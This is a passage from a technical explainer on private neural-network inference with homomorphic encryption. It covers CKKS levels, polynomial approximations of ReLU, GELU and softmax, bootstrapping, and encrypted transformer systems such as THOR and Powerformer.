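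2. The result now has three parts, and multiplying two such results would give five. To get back to two, the server uses an extra key that the client prepared in advance, an encryption of $s^2$ multiplied by a large number $P$. With $P = 100{,}000$, this key might be (153,091, 123,456), which decrypts to 400,003. The server multiplies both numbers by the third part, 5,400, divides by $P$ and rounds, which gives 8,267 and 6,667. It adds these to the first two parts and gets (15,099, 22,852), which decrypts to 60,803.
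3. The scale has grown to $100^2$. The server divides both parts by 100 and gets (151, 229), which decrypts to 609, or 6.09 at the old scale.

Cryptographers call step 2 relinearisation, and *Three-Input Ciphertext Multiplication for Homomorphic Encryption* (2024) gives the general formulas. $P$ controls the noise. The extra key contains noise of 3, and multiplying by 5,400 increases it to 16,200. Dividing by $P$ then reduces it to less than 1.

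Step 3, called rescaling, also divides the modulus by 100, leaving 1,000. Another multiplication would produce a number near $609^2$, or about 371,000, which is too large for that modulus. The toy ciphertext therefore allowed only one multiplication, or one level. Each extra level requires a starting modulus 100 times larger. Without rescaling, the modulus would have to grow much faster, because each successive multiplication doubles the number of digits that noise and message take up, as *SoK* (2021), a survey of compilers for this kind of encryption, explains.

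The client can't choose an arbitrarily large modulus, because for a given polynomial length, a larger modulus makes the scheme easier to break. The usual security tables allow 109 bits for 4,096 coefficients and 881 bits for 32,768, and $P$ counts towards the limit. At 40 bits per level, 881 bits allow about twenty levels at most.

### Counting levels

The multiplicative depth of a computation is the largest number of multiplications it does one after another. To compute $x^8$, a server can multiply by $x$ seven times, which takes seven levels, or square three times, which takes three. A polynomial of degree $d$ needs roughly $\log_2 d$ levels. Additions take no levels, but under CKKS multiplying by a weight takes one, because the weight has its own scale.

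Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, gave the first demonstration of a network running entirely on encrypted data, with the square function $x^2$ as its activation. *nGraph-HE2* (2019), a later system that runs the same network under CKKS, gives its layers:

| Step | Output | Levels used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution of a 28-by-28 image | 845 numbers | 1 |
| Square | 845 numbers | 2 |
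| Weighted sums | 100 numbers | 3 |
| Square | 100 numbers | 4 |
| Weighted sums | 10 scores, one per digit | 5 |

The original network read handwritten digits with 99% accuracy and made about 59,000 predictions an hour on one PC. That throughput comes from packing. Each ciphertext holds the same pixel of 4,096 different images, and the server takes about 250 seconds for the whole batch. A client with one image waits just as long and leaves 4,095 places empty. (The slower and less accurate figures in the *GELU-Net* comparison must come from a different set-up.)

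Depth makes larger networks hard. ResNet-20 has 19 layers of ReLUs and 20 layers of weighted sums, so even with squares in place of the ReLUs it would use 39 levels. The server has to refresh its ciphertexts before the levels run out, as the next section explains.

### A parabola in place of ReLU

Squaring is a poor imitation of ReLU, since it turns −2 into 4. On inputs between −1 and 1, a much better choice is

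$$\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{16},$$

which never misses ReLU by more than 1/16. The error reaches that size at −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1, with alternating signs, and by a theorem of Chebyshev's this means that no other quadratic does better, and no cubic either. It also takes only one level. The formula equals $\tfrac12(x+\tfrac12)^2 - \tfrac1{16}$, so the server can build the shift and the factor into the layer's weights and bias, square once and subtract 1/16.

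Outside that range the parabola approximates ReLU poorly. At $x = 4$ it gives about 10.1 instead of 4, and at $x = -4$ about 6.1 instead of 0. The error grows with further layers. If a value of 4 passes through three such activations with weights of 1 in between, it becomes 10, then 56, then 1,580, while ReLU would have left it at 4.

The server can stretch the parabola to cover inputs from $-B$ to $B$, but the error grows to $B/16$. *Precise Approximation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Homomorphically Encrypted Data* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) used $B = 50$ for networks that classify small colour images and $B = 400$ for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The best parabola would be off by up to about 3 on the first range and up to 25 on the second. Because ReLU has a corner at 0, halving the error takes a polynomial of about twice the degree. *PRISM* (2025)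 fits a polynomial of degree 4 to ReLU between −7 and 7 and still has an error of 0.331 at the worst point. It uses softplus instead, a smooth relative of ReLU that low-degree polynomials match more closely.

### Retraining the network around the polynomial

If the polynomial isn't accurate for all the values the network produces, training can keep those values in the range where it is. Batch normalisation, a standard layer that shifts and rescales values, is not enough for this. It controls their mean and spread but doesn't bound them, as *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2019) points out, and one outlier in the wrong place can change the prediction.

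One training method adds a penalty whenever an activation's input leaves the intended range. *Efficient and High-Accuracy Private CNN Inference with Helper-Assisted Malicious Security* (2025) combines this penalty with clipping, which cuts values off at the edge of the range. Clipping is needed early in training, when the penalty has not yet taken effect and the values can explode. The finished network runs without clipping, which requires a comparison that a polynomial can't compute. The method also uses distillation, in which the new network is trained to match an ordinary network's outputs as well as the correct labels.

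The network also has to train well with the polynomial. The slope of $x^2$ is $2x$, which has no upper limit, so the corrections that training sends back through the layers can grow too large in a deep network. In *Faster CryptoNets* (2018), a network with eight convolutional layers reached 86.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, when trained with ReLU, but only 59.88% with the square function and about 76% with better quadratics. *On Polynomial Approximations for Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable ReLU Networks* (2020) reports that even changing $x^2$ to $x^2 + x$ raised accuracy by up to 9.4%.

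Park, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *AESPA*, chose the quadratic differently. They assumed that the inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and took the parabola with the smallest average squared error under that curve. It works out to about

$$0.2x^2 + 0.5x + 0.2.$$

This parabola is less accurate than the earlier one near 0, where it gives 0.2, but more accurate at 4 and −4, where it gives 5.4 and 1.4 instead of 10.1 and 6.1. Park and colleagues also normalise the linear and quadratic parts separately during training, so that the quadratic part can't dominate. They designed the network for a *Delphi*-style protocol, but it also suits a server that works alone.

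Their method lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, by half a percentage point, but it lowered the deeper ResNet-32's by almost eight. They trace this larger loss to the network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back just before a ReLU. Their method doesn't support that arrangement. A variant called pre-activation ResNet, which puts the activation elsewhere, recovers only part of the loss, although they consider it a solution. Its polynomial version scored 67.85%, compared with 71.66% for the original ResNet-32 with ReLU.

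### Building a precise ReLU from small polynomials

Retraining requires the training data, and not every provider has it. Lee and colleagues keep the trained weights and make the polynomial precise instead. They start from the identity

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12\big(x + x\cdot \mathrm{sgn}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}(x)$ is 1 for positive and −1 for negative numbers. A chain of small polynomials can approximate the sign function, each taking the previous one's output as its input. A simple example is $f(x) = (3x - x^3)/2$, which pushes any number between −1 and 1 towards the nearer end. Starting from 0.3, repeated use gives 0.44, 0.61, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.996. The formula for ReLU then gives 0.2994 instead of 0.3, and for −0.3 it gives −0.0006 instead of 0. Numbers very close to 0 take longer to reach an end. That does little harm, because the formula multiplies the sign by $x$, which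 is tiny in those cases.

Lee and colleagues use better polynomials than this one. For an error of at most $2^{-13}$ on inputs between −1 and 1, they chain polynomials of degrees 15, 15 and 27. These take 4, 4 and 5 levels, and the final multiplication by $x$ takes one more, 14 in total. A single polynomial of the same precision would need a degree of about 1,150 and nearly three times as many ciphertext multiplications.

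With the original weights of ResNet-20, accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the approximation error. It was 10%, the same as guessing, at an error of $2^{-9}$, and rose to 20% at $2^{-10}$, 81% at $2^{-11}$ and 88% at $2^{-13}$. After ten rounds of retraining, accuracy was about 80% even at an error of $2^{-7}$, with half as many levels.

The table compares networks with ReLU and with polynomials on the same test images:

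| Network | Images | With ReLU | With polynomials | Levels per activation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 86.76% | 59.88% | 1 | *Faster CryptoNets* |
| ResNet-18, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 77.93% | 77.40% | 1 | Park and colleagues |
| ResNet-32, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 71.66% | 63.98% | 1 | Park and colleagues |
| ResNet-32, retrained | Tiny ImageNet | 55.06% | 43.04% | 1 | Park and colleagues |
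| ResNet-20, original weights | CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 88.41% | 15 | Lee and colleagues |
| ResNet-152, original weights | ImageNet | 78.31% | 77.52% | 15 | Lee and colleagues |

The 19 ReLU layers of ResNet-20 would take 266 levels, at 14 levels each. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning with Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Deep Neural Network* (2021) ran that network with polynomials of the same three degrees and had to refresh the ciphertexts twice for every ReLU layer.

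Recent work on image networks has mostly returned to low-degree polynomials. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a quadratic that takes two levels, retrains ResNet-20 with distillation, and keeps 95% to 99% of the original accuracy. But the client runs the first layers unencrypted, using public weights, so this result is weak evidence for how a network that is polynomial from end to end would perform. *AutoPoly-HE* (2026) automates the search for a suitable polynomial. It did well on CIFAR-10 and on brain scans, but deeper convolutional networks still lost accuracy on CIFAR-100.

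### Softmax, GELU and layer normalisation

Transformers usually use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU is a smooth function that multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. It gives 2.69 at 2.7 and −0.01 at −2.7, and beyond those points it is practically ReLU. *EncFormer* (2026) therefore uses a polynomial only between −2.7 and 2.7. Choosing between the pieces requires a comparison, which the two parties in EncFormer compute jointly. A server working alone needs a single polynomial for the whole range. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one of degree 23, which takes five levels.

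Softmax is harder, because it contains exponentials, which grow very fast, and a division. The server can keep the exponentials small by shrinking all the scores first and undoing the shrinking afterwards. If it squares every probability in a softmax and divides by the sum of the squares, it gets the softmax of the doubled scores. For the scores 4 and 0, the server can start with 1 and 0, whose softmax is 0.73 and 0.27. Squaring and dividing gives 0.88 and 0.12, and doing it again gives 0.98 and 0.02, which is the softmax of 4 and 0.

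To divide by a hidden number $c$, the server can start from a guess $y$ for $1/c$ and repeatedly replace it with $y(2 - cy)$, which uses only multiplications and a subtraction. For $c = 0.607$ and a first guess of 1, three rounds give 1.39, 1.61 and 1.647, the last of which matches the true value to three decimal places. Each round takes two levels. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, requires an inverse square root, which similar methods can compute.

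All these approximations work only on a limited range, and large language models produce extreme values. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose open-source system Themis runs the language model Llama 3 under CKKS, note that in the standard bound the degree grows in proportion to the width of the range. A few outliers therefore make the polynomial more expensive for every value. They use two existing remedies:

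- Some outliers come from special tokens at the start of a text. The server puts a fixed public prefix in front of the client's prompt and processes it in the clear, so that these outliers arise outside the encrypted computation.
- Others sit in a few coordinates of the hidden vectors. Rotating the vectors spreads them out. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) can become (4, 4, 4, 4). The server merges the rotation into the weights beforehand, so it takes no encrypted operations.

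Fan and colleagues first limit the error in each function to $2^{-12}$, which earlier simulations on Llama models had found leaves perplexity unchanged. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. They then allow larger errors where the model tolerates them. Softmax can be very sensitive to error. *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* (2026) reports that computing only the softmax of GPT-2 with 4 bits instead of 20 raised the model's perplexity from 24 to 888.

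Other researchers change the transformer instead. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Powerformer* replaces softmax and layer normalisation with power and linear functions, which makes inference faster but requires retraining. *ENSI* (2025) replaces softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, which removes the division by a sum. It needs no further pretraining.

### Is it still the same model?

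A hospital may have chosen a network because a clinical trial tested it, but the server evaluates a different function under encryption. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two functions give the same answers. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 68.13% to 69.76% after the replacement, so the polynomial version gave a different answer for at least 815 of the 50,000 test images. The real number could be much higher, because newly correct and newly wrong answers cancel out in the average.

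Unusual inputs are the most worrying because a scan unlike anything in the training data is more likely to push a value out of range, where the polynomial is wildly wrong, and the server can't detect this. Fan and colleagues set their ranges from sample texts. The typical size of the values was about the same in two different collections of text, but some layers deviated. They say the samples guarantee nothing about other inputs, so they add safety margins.

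Defenders of polynomials can answer that closeness is available at a price. Lee and colleagues prove that, as long as all values stay in range, each additional bit of precision halves the bound on how far the network's outputs can move. For a classifier, moreover, the outputs may move as long as the top class stays the same. Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference*, build on this for networks with one hidden layer. With two classes, replacing ReLU by $\alpha y^2 + \beta y + \eta$ turns the network's score into

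$$\alpha\, Q(x) + \beta\, H(x) + \text{constant},$$

where $Q$ is the output layer's weighted sum of the squared hidden values and $H$ is the score the network would give with no activation at all. Each sample input becomes a point $(Q, H)$ in a plane. A quadratic that reproduces all the original decisions exists exactly when a straight line separates the points of the two classes, and the line gives the coefficients. If a few points are in the way, the method settles for a line that gets nearly all of them right. Li, Wu and Miao are careful about the guarantee, which covers only the sample inputs and only one replaced layer.

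A provider can also train a polynomial network from the start, instead of converting an existing one, and test that network, so that the hospital gets exactly what the trial examined. *Towards Zero Rotation and Beyond* (Cai, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues for designing networks for encryption because encryption changes how architectures rank in speed. DenseNet-169 needs slightly fewer operations than ResNet-50 without encryption but takes about one and a half times as long with it. Training from the start seems the better reply for new image classifiers. It is much less convincing for a large language model, which few organisations can afford to train twice.

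Someone who needs the released model unchanged can go back to having the client compute the nonlinear functions. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) computes the weighted sums and attention products under CKKS, but has the client decrypt the inputs to softmax, GELU and the inverse square root, evaluate these functions in ordinary double precision, and encrypt the results. Encrypting again also restores the levels. The client sees hidden values, as in the first answer, but this can't expose secret weights because the model's weights are already public.

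## Fourth answer: fully homomorphic encryption with bootstrapping

The client of the genomic system holds the key, so it can restore all the levels of its results by decrypting them and encrypting them again. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way for the server to restore the levels without the client's help and without learning the key or the data. This removed the limit on how long a server can compute on encrypted numbers, a goal that Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos had set out in 1978 without finding a secure scheme.

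### Decrypting under encryption

Decryption is a computation that takes a ciphertext and a key and produces a message. The server already has the ciphertext, and the client can give it an encrypted copy of the key. The server then runs the decryption formula on the encrypted key, treating the numbers in the noisy ciphertext as known constants. The results stay encrypted, so the server gets a new encryption of the message instead of the message itself. The new ciphertext's noise comes from running the formula and does not depend on how noisy the old one was.

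In Ishai and Paskin's protocol, the server also used ciphertexts as constants inside another layer of encryption, but the layers accumulated and the client had to remove them at the end. With bootstrapping, the server removes the inner layer as it computes.

Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* explains bootstrapping with an analogy to a jewellery shop. The owner, Alice, distrusts her workers, so she locks the gold in a transparent box with gloves built into its sides. A worker can assemble a ring inside but can't take anything out. However, the gloves stiffen after a minute, and some rings take an hour. So Alice also hands out a second box with the key to the first locked inside it. When the first box's gloves stiffen, the worker pushes that box through a slot into the second, unlocks it there, and continues with fresh gloves.

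Bootstrapping helps only if a scheme can evaluate its own decryption formula and still have capacity left for useful work. Gentry's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices* proves that any scheme able to evaluate a version of its decryption formula slightly extended to include such work can be used to build a scheme that evaluates any computation. The client also has to assume that it is safe to publish an encryption of the secret key under that same key, which goes beyond the usual Ring-LWE assumption.

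For a lattice ciphertext $(b, a)$, decryption starts by computing $b + a\cdot s$. The server knows $a$ and $b$, so this is an affine function of the key $s$, which even an additive scheme could compute. The reduction modulo $q$ and the rounding that follow are the hard part. CKKS and TFHE, the two schemes that most encrypted networks use, handle these steps differently.

### Refreshing a CKKS ciphertext

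Suppose a worn ciphertext has the modulus 100,000 and the scale 100, the key is $s = 2$, and the two parts are (40,151, 80,229). Decryption gives $40{,}151 + 2\cdot 80{,}229 = 200{,}609$, which is 609 modulo 100,000, the 6.09 of the earlier example. As there, the ciphertext has no room for another multiplication. The server refreshes it in four steps:

1. It raises the modulus. It keeps the same two numbers but from now on computes modulo something vastly larger, such as $10^{40}$. The decryption formula now yields 200,609 without wrapping around, which is the message plus an unwanted $2 \times 100{,}000$. The server doesn't know the 2, because it depends on the key, but the multiple is always small because the key's coefficients are small.
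2. It moves the coefficients into slots. A real ciphertext has tens of thousands of coefficients, each with its own unwanted multiple, while the server's multiplications act on slots. A linear map much like a Fourier transform does the moving, and the server evaluates it with rotations and multiplications by known constants.
3. It removes the multiples. Exact reduction modulo 100,000 has a graph like a saw blade, and no polynomial can follow the jumps. Close to each multiple of 100,000, however, the saw blade almost coincides with a sine wave, and polynomials approximate sines well:

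$$\frac{100{,}000}{2\pi}\,\sin\!\Big(\frac{2\pi\cdot 200{,}609}{100{,}000}\Big) \approx 608.85.$$

4. It moves the results from the slots back into coefficients.

The answer is 608.85 instead of 609, and the error would be greater if the message were larger relative to the modulus. CKKS treats noise as part of the message, so this procedure restores levels without removing any noise, and it adds a little.

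The last three steps themselves consist of multiplications. In common settings they use about fifteen levels, with the sine taking the largest share. A polynomial length of 32,768 allows about twenty levels, which would leave very few for the network, so transformer systems use a length of 65,536. THOR, a system for encrypted transformers by Moon, Yoo and colleagues, has 13 levels for computation between refreshes.

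Two considerations conflict in choosing where in the network to refresh. Operations other than refreshing take longer on ciphertexts with more levels, almost in proportion, so the big matrix products are best done just before a refresh, when few levels remain. But it is also best to refresh where the data fills the fewest ciphertexts. In BERT-base, the language model that most of this work uses, a text of 128 tokens is a table of $128 \times 768$ numbers, which fits into three ciphertexts of 32,768 slots. The feed-forward part of each block widens the table to $128 \times 3{,}072$, or twelve ciphertexts, before GELU and narrows it again afterwards.

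Each of those two matrix products takes two levels, according to *Efficient Homomorphic Matrix Computation for Secure Transformer Inference* (Kim, 2026). THOR's GELU chains polynomials of degree 31 and 27, which take about five levels each. The total is 14 levels, one more than a refresh provides, so on this count the server has to refresh somewhere in the wide middle. A GELU one level shallower could save the server several refreshes per block.

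Compilers now search for good placements automatically. *Orion* (2023) translates a network written in the PyTorch framework into a CKKS program and handles both packing and noise. *Network and Compiler Optimizations for Efficient Linear Algebra Kernels* (2025) extends Orion to products of two encrypted matrices, which transformers need. Two later compilers, DaCapo and HALO, focus on the refreshes, and HALO focuses on those inside loops. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) addresses the same problem for text generation.

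### A table lookup that also refreshes

TFHE encrypts small whole numbers one at a time. Its developers call its bootstrapping programmable because it can apply any function of one number while it refreshes the ciphertext. In 2017 Bourse, Minelli, Paillier and colleagues built a network whose neurons output only a sign, which the bootstrapping computed. It classified encrypted handwritten digits with over 96% accuracy in less than 1.7 seconds. Chillotti, Joye and Paillier then reported experiments with arbitrary functions in *Programmable Bootstrapping Enables Efficient Homomorphic Inference of Deep Neural Networks*.

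For ReLU on whole numbers from −4 to 3, for example, the server writes the eight outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 into a list, each four times in a row, which makes 32 entries. The repeats absorb noise. The input 2 belongs to positions 24 to 27, and its ciphertext encodes position 26. If noise shifts that to 27, the entry is still 2.

The server now has to bring entry 27 to the front of the list without learning the number 27. In TFHE the key is a string of bits, here 1, 0, 1. The ciphertext consists of the number 31 and one further number for each key bit, 10, 33 and 50, and decryption adds up those whose bit is 1:

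$$31 + 10 + 50 = 91 \equiv 27 \pmod{64}.$$

The server turns the list by 31 places, which it can do openly. For the first key bit it prepares two versions of the list, one as it is and one turned by a further 10 places, and uses an encrypted copy of the bit to select between them. The selection formula, $s_0 + x(s_1 - s_0)$, is the one that chose between two branches in a branching program. It does the same with 33 and 50. In total the list turns by 91 places, one full turn of 64 plus 27, and the server extracts the front entry as a new ciphertext of 2. (The list has 32 entries but a full turn takes 64 places, because the entries are coefficients of a polynomial and each reappears with its sign flipped after 32.)

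The noise in the new ciphertext comes only from the selections. As long as the old noise stays within the run of repeats, the output is exactly ReLU. Stoian and colleagues use this to build networks with integer weights and activations that compute exactly under encryption. A hospital could therefore test such a network unencrypted and, barring a rare decoding failure, get the same answers from the encrypted one, which no CKKS system can guarantee.

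Exact results take more computation as numbers grow, because each extra bit of precision doubles the number of table entries, and the list of coefficients grows with it. Even a neuron that multiplies 784 four-bit inputs by four-bit weights can produce sums that need 18 bits, and a table for 18 bits has 262,144 entries before any are repeated. Designers can round the sum to its leading bits first, which loses some accuracy, or split it into digits with a small table for each, which takes more lookups. Some functions tolerate little rounding, such as the softmax in GPT-2, which failed at 4 bits.

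Each lookup also processes only one number. *Homomorphic Encryption 101*, by Zama, the developer of a widely used TFHE library, gives a time of a few tens of milliseconds per bootstrapping. At 20 milliseconds each, the 188,000 ReLUs of ResNet-20 would take about an hour if run one after another. Attention also needs products of encrypted numbers. Two lookups can compute a product by computing squares, since $xy = \big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big)/4$, so the 12.6 million products behind one layer's attention scores would take 25 million lookups, or almost six days. Lookups can run in parallel, but a single CKKS refresh processes up to 32,768 numbers, which largely explains why encrypted transformers mostly use CKKS.

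### One transformer block under CKKS

The client splits its text into tokens, looks up each token's vector, encrypts the vectors and sends them to the provider. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) describes this client-side lookup as the norm. The provider therefore has to share its embedding table, the list of those vectors, with the client. In THOR this reveals nothing secret, because the table is unchanged from the public version of BERT.

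A block starts with matrix products. Rotations again take a lot of computation there, and according to *FEnc²* (2026), so do products of two ciphertexts. A rotated ciphertext decrypts under a changed key, so the server has to convert it back to the original key, using a computationally heavy step called key switching. Relinearisation, which follows the multiplication of two ciphertexts, is the same kind of step.

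THOR keeps rotations down by storing both matrices as diagonals that wrap around the edges. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The server stores $A$ as (1, 4) and (2, 3), and $B$ as (5, 8) and (7, 6). Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives one diagonal of the product:

$$(1,4)\cdot(5,8) + (2,3)\cdot(7,6) = (5,32)+(14,18) = (19, 50).$$

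For the other diagonal the server first swaps the entries of $A$'s lists:

$$(3,2)\cdot(5,8) + (4,1)\cdot(7,6) = (15,16)+(28,6) = (43, 22).$$

If $A$ holds the provider's weights, the server rearranges them in advance without rotating ciphertexts. It still needs some encrypted rotations because each ciphertext holds many diagonals. THOR packs 16 diagonals from each of the 12 attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step, into one ciphertext. In attention both matrices are encrypted, so the server has to rotate ciphertexts. Several of them need the same rotation, so the server multiplies and adds first and then rotates the sum once, which avoids about half the rotations.

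With these methods, Moon and colleagues need 180 key switches to compute a layer's queries, keys and values, 444 to compute the attention scores and 492 to apply the attention weights. By their count, NEXUS, an earlier system, needs 3.5 million to compute the queries, keys and values. However, they compare the systems on a single text, while NEXUS's packing suits many texts at once.

The diagonal layout also helps with the softmax, which has to sum the exponentials in each row of the score matrix. In the lists (1, 4) and (2, 3), both entries of a row sit at the same position, so adding the lists gives the row sums 3 and 7 without any rotation. The normalisation layers compute their means and variances in the same way. THOR's layouts are also designed so that each block's output has the form the next block needs.

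Softmax is still the deepest part of the block. Scores in the test data ranged from −70 to 70. THOR shifts them below zero and applies the shrink-and-square method of the previous section with a factor of 8. This takes 30 levels, and each of the three normalisations needs its own bootstrapping.

Park, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Powerformer*, get rid of most of that depth by changing the model. They replace softmax by

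$$\frac{(x+5)^5}{R},$$

where $R$ is a constant that they fix during training, so the server never divides by a hidden number. The function takes 3 levels. They treat layer normalisation similarly and train the new model to imitate the old one.

A drawback is that the attention weights no longer always add up to 1. Suppose $R$ is right for the scores 4 and 0, which give $9^5 = 59{,}049$ and $5^5 = 3{,}125$. Then $R = 62{,}174$ and the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. With the same $R$, the scores 1 and 0 get weights of 0.13 and 0.05, where softmax would give 0.73 and 0.27. The model has to be trained to work with such weights. In some training runs its internal values grew out of control. Enlarging the constant in the normalisation layers by a fifth prevented this for texts of 128 tokens. Texts of 256 tokens needed a factor of 1.9, and accuracy on a question-answering task fell from 76.3% to 75.6%.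 That loss is small, but it may be larger for texts of many thousands of tokens.

Both systems ran BERT-base on 128 tokens with the same type of GPU. The table gives seconds for the whole model.

| Operation | THOR | Powerformer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix products with known weights | 176 | 183 |
| Products of two encrypted matrices | 53 | 48 |
| Softmax | 16 | 1 |
| Layer normalisation | 11 | 1 |
| GELU | 29 | 8 |
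| Final classification layers | 3 | 0.2 |
| Bootstrapping | 338 | 104 |
| Total | 626 | 345 |

The simpler functions save 46 seconds directly and account for much of the 234 seconds saved on bootstrapping. Powerformer's products with known weights need about a third fewer key switches than THOR's but take slightly longer, because the server does them at higher levels to avoid refreshes.

THOR's accuracy was 84.8%, compared with 85.3% for the original model, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The difference is two of the 408 sentence pairs in the validation set, too few to distinguish from no loss. A validation set this small would not reveal a moderate loss either.

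*Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) kept the softmax and still reduced the time to 100.5 seconds on one GPU. Its tricyclic packing suits parallel attention heads because it multiplies many pairs of matrices at once, using as few levels as possible. The softmax needs the largest score to keep its exponentials in range, and *Tricycle* estimates that score statistically because finding it exactly would take a long series of encrypted comparisons. The reported speed-ups of 6 times over THOR and 3.4 times over Powerformer match the ratios to the times printed in those two papers, so faster hardware or software may account for part of the gain.

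### Writing text one token at a time

BERT processes a text once to classify it, but a chat model generates text and must compare each new token with all earlier ones. Ordinary systems store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. An encrypted system can do this too, and *CryptoGen* (2026) is about such reuse. Reusing a stored ciphertext doesn't lower its level, because a multiplication lowers only the level of its result. Packing is harder, because one new token adds only 768 numbers, which fill about 2% of a ciphertext's slots. The server must either leave the rest unused or perform rotations to merge new tokens with old ones.

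After the last block, the server holds an encrypted score for every token in the vocabulary. It could send these to the client, which would pick a token and encrypt that token's vector for the next round. But the client would then have to stay online for one round trip per token, and it would see all the scores instead of only the chosen token.

To choose a token under encryption, the server can use inverse transform sampling. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the running totals are 0.5, 0.8 and 1. The server draws a random number between 0 and 1 and takes the first token whose total exceeds it, so 0.6 selects the second. The server can draw the number openly, because it doesn't know the totals. It needs an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the others, so that it can compute the next input vector as a sum of the embedding table's rows weighted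 by that list.

Comparisons under CKKS are approximate, however. If the random number is 0.7999, the list may give half the weight to the second token and half to the third, and the next input is then a blend of two words. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) deals with this by rearranging the vocabulary so that neighbours have similar vectors, because a blend of "big" and "large" does little harm. Finding a good order resembles finding a short route through many cities.

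Two of Gentry's general observations about encrypted computation matter for chat models. The server can't tell when the text has ended, so the parties must fix the length of the answer in advance and pad or cut it. The server also can't decide which work to skip based on the data, because that would reveal something about the data. Many language models save computation with a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Under encryption the server would have to run all of them for every token.

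### One message each way

The case for this approach is strong wherever a long wait is acceptable. With bootstrapping, a server can work alone on networks of any depth. Even with a large model, the client sends one message, can go offline until the reply, and never sees a hidden layer's sums. Kun (2026), who develops Google's compiler for homomorphic encryption, writes in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the machine running the program gets no information, not even one bit, about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between.

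Gentry also requires a fully homomorphic scheme to be compact, meaning that the size of the answer and the work of decrypting it don't depend on the function. A phone could decrypt the output of a model with a trillion weights as easily as that of a small one. In Ishai and Paskin's scheme, by contrast, the reply grew with the length of the program.

### The keys the client has to send

Before its first query, the client must generate and upload evaluation keys. These are encryptions of pieces of the secret key, and the server needs them for relinearisation, rotation and bootstrapping. Under CKKS, each rotation distance requires its own key.

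The keys are large. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of about 1,700 bits, which is near the security limit for that length, takes 14 MB. A key made of three pairs of polynomials takes 84 MB, or 42 MB if the client replaces the random half of each pair with a short seed from which the server can regenerate it. Forty keys of the smaller size would take 1.7 GB. Uploading them would take 22 minutes over the slow connection that Biswas and colleagues assumed, 1.25 MB per second, and the server would have to store a set for every client.

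The server needs fewer keys if it composes rotations. It can rotate by 5, for example, by rotating by 4 and then by 1, so 15 keys, one for each power of two from 1 to 16,384, are enough to rotate 32,768 slots by any distance. A composed rotation takes several key switches instead of one, so using fewer keys makes the upload smaller but the answer slower.

This overhead occurs only once, whereas the parties in the *Delphi* protocol have to repeat its offline phase for every prediction. It would be small for a hospital that sends thousands of scans, but someone with a single question would need far more resources for the keys than for the question.

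### Hiding the weights from the client

Fully homomorphic encryption protects the client's data from the server. The model's weights also need protection from the client, but encryption can't provide it because the client holds the decryption key. Moon and colleagues state a security goal for THOR that covers only the client's input.

The weights can leak through the noise, as in the small lattice example. After a whole network and many refreshes, the noise depends on the weights in a far more complicated way, but nothing guarantees that it is harmless. Under CKKS, the client sees the noise in the last digits of the answer. The reply's unused slots may also contain leftover intermediate values.

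Cryptographers call the missing property circuit privacy. A scheme has it if the returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation beyond its result, so that anyone who knew only the result could have produced an equivalent ciphertext. The server usually achieves this by drowning the noise. It multiplies the unused slots by zero, then adds an encryption of zero, as with Paillier, to make the ciphertext's random part fresh, along with a random number much larger than the noise. If the noise under two different sets of weights differs by at most 10, and the random number comes from a range of ten million, the two cases overlap except for about one part in a million, which is the client's best chance of telling them apart. A real system would use a much wider range. The answer must be scaled well above the added noise to remain readable, which uses up some of the modulus. Alternatively,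 the server can refresh the result several times, adding a little noise each time, until no trace of the original is left.

The objection is correct about the encryption but not very damaging to the approach. Only the final result goes to the client, so the server has to hide the noise once per answer, not at every layer. A system that skips this step to save time protects the client's input but not the server's model.

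## Fifth answer: a second server or sealed hardware

Fully homomorphic encryption takes so much computation because one machine holds all the client's ciphertexts and must never get the key. A client willing to trust a little more can avoid most of that work. It can divide the input between two servers whose operators promise not to combine what they hold, or have the model run on readable data inside a processor that its operator can't look into.

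### Two servers that each hold half

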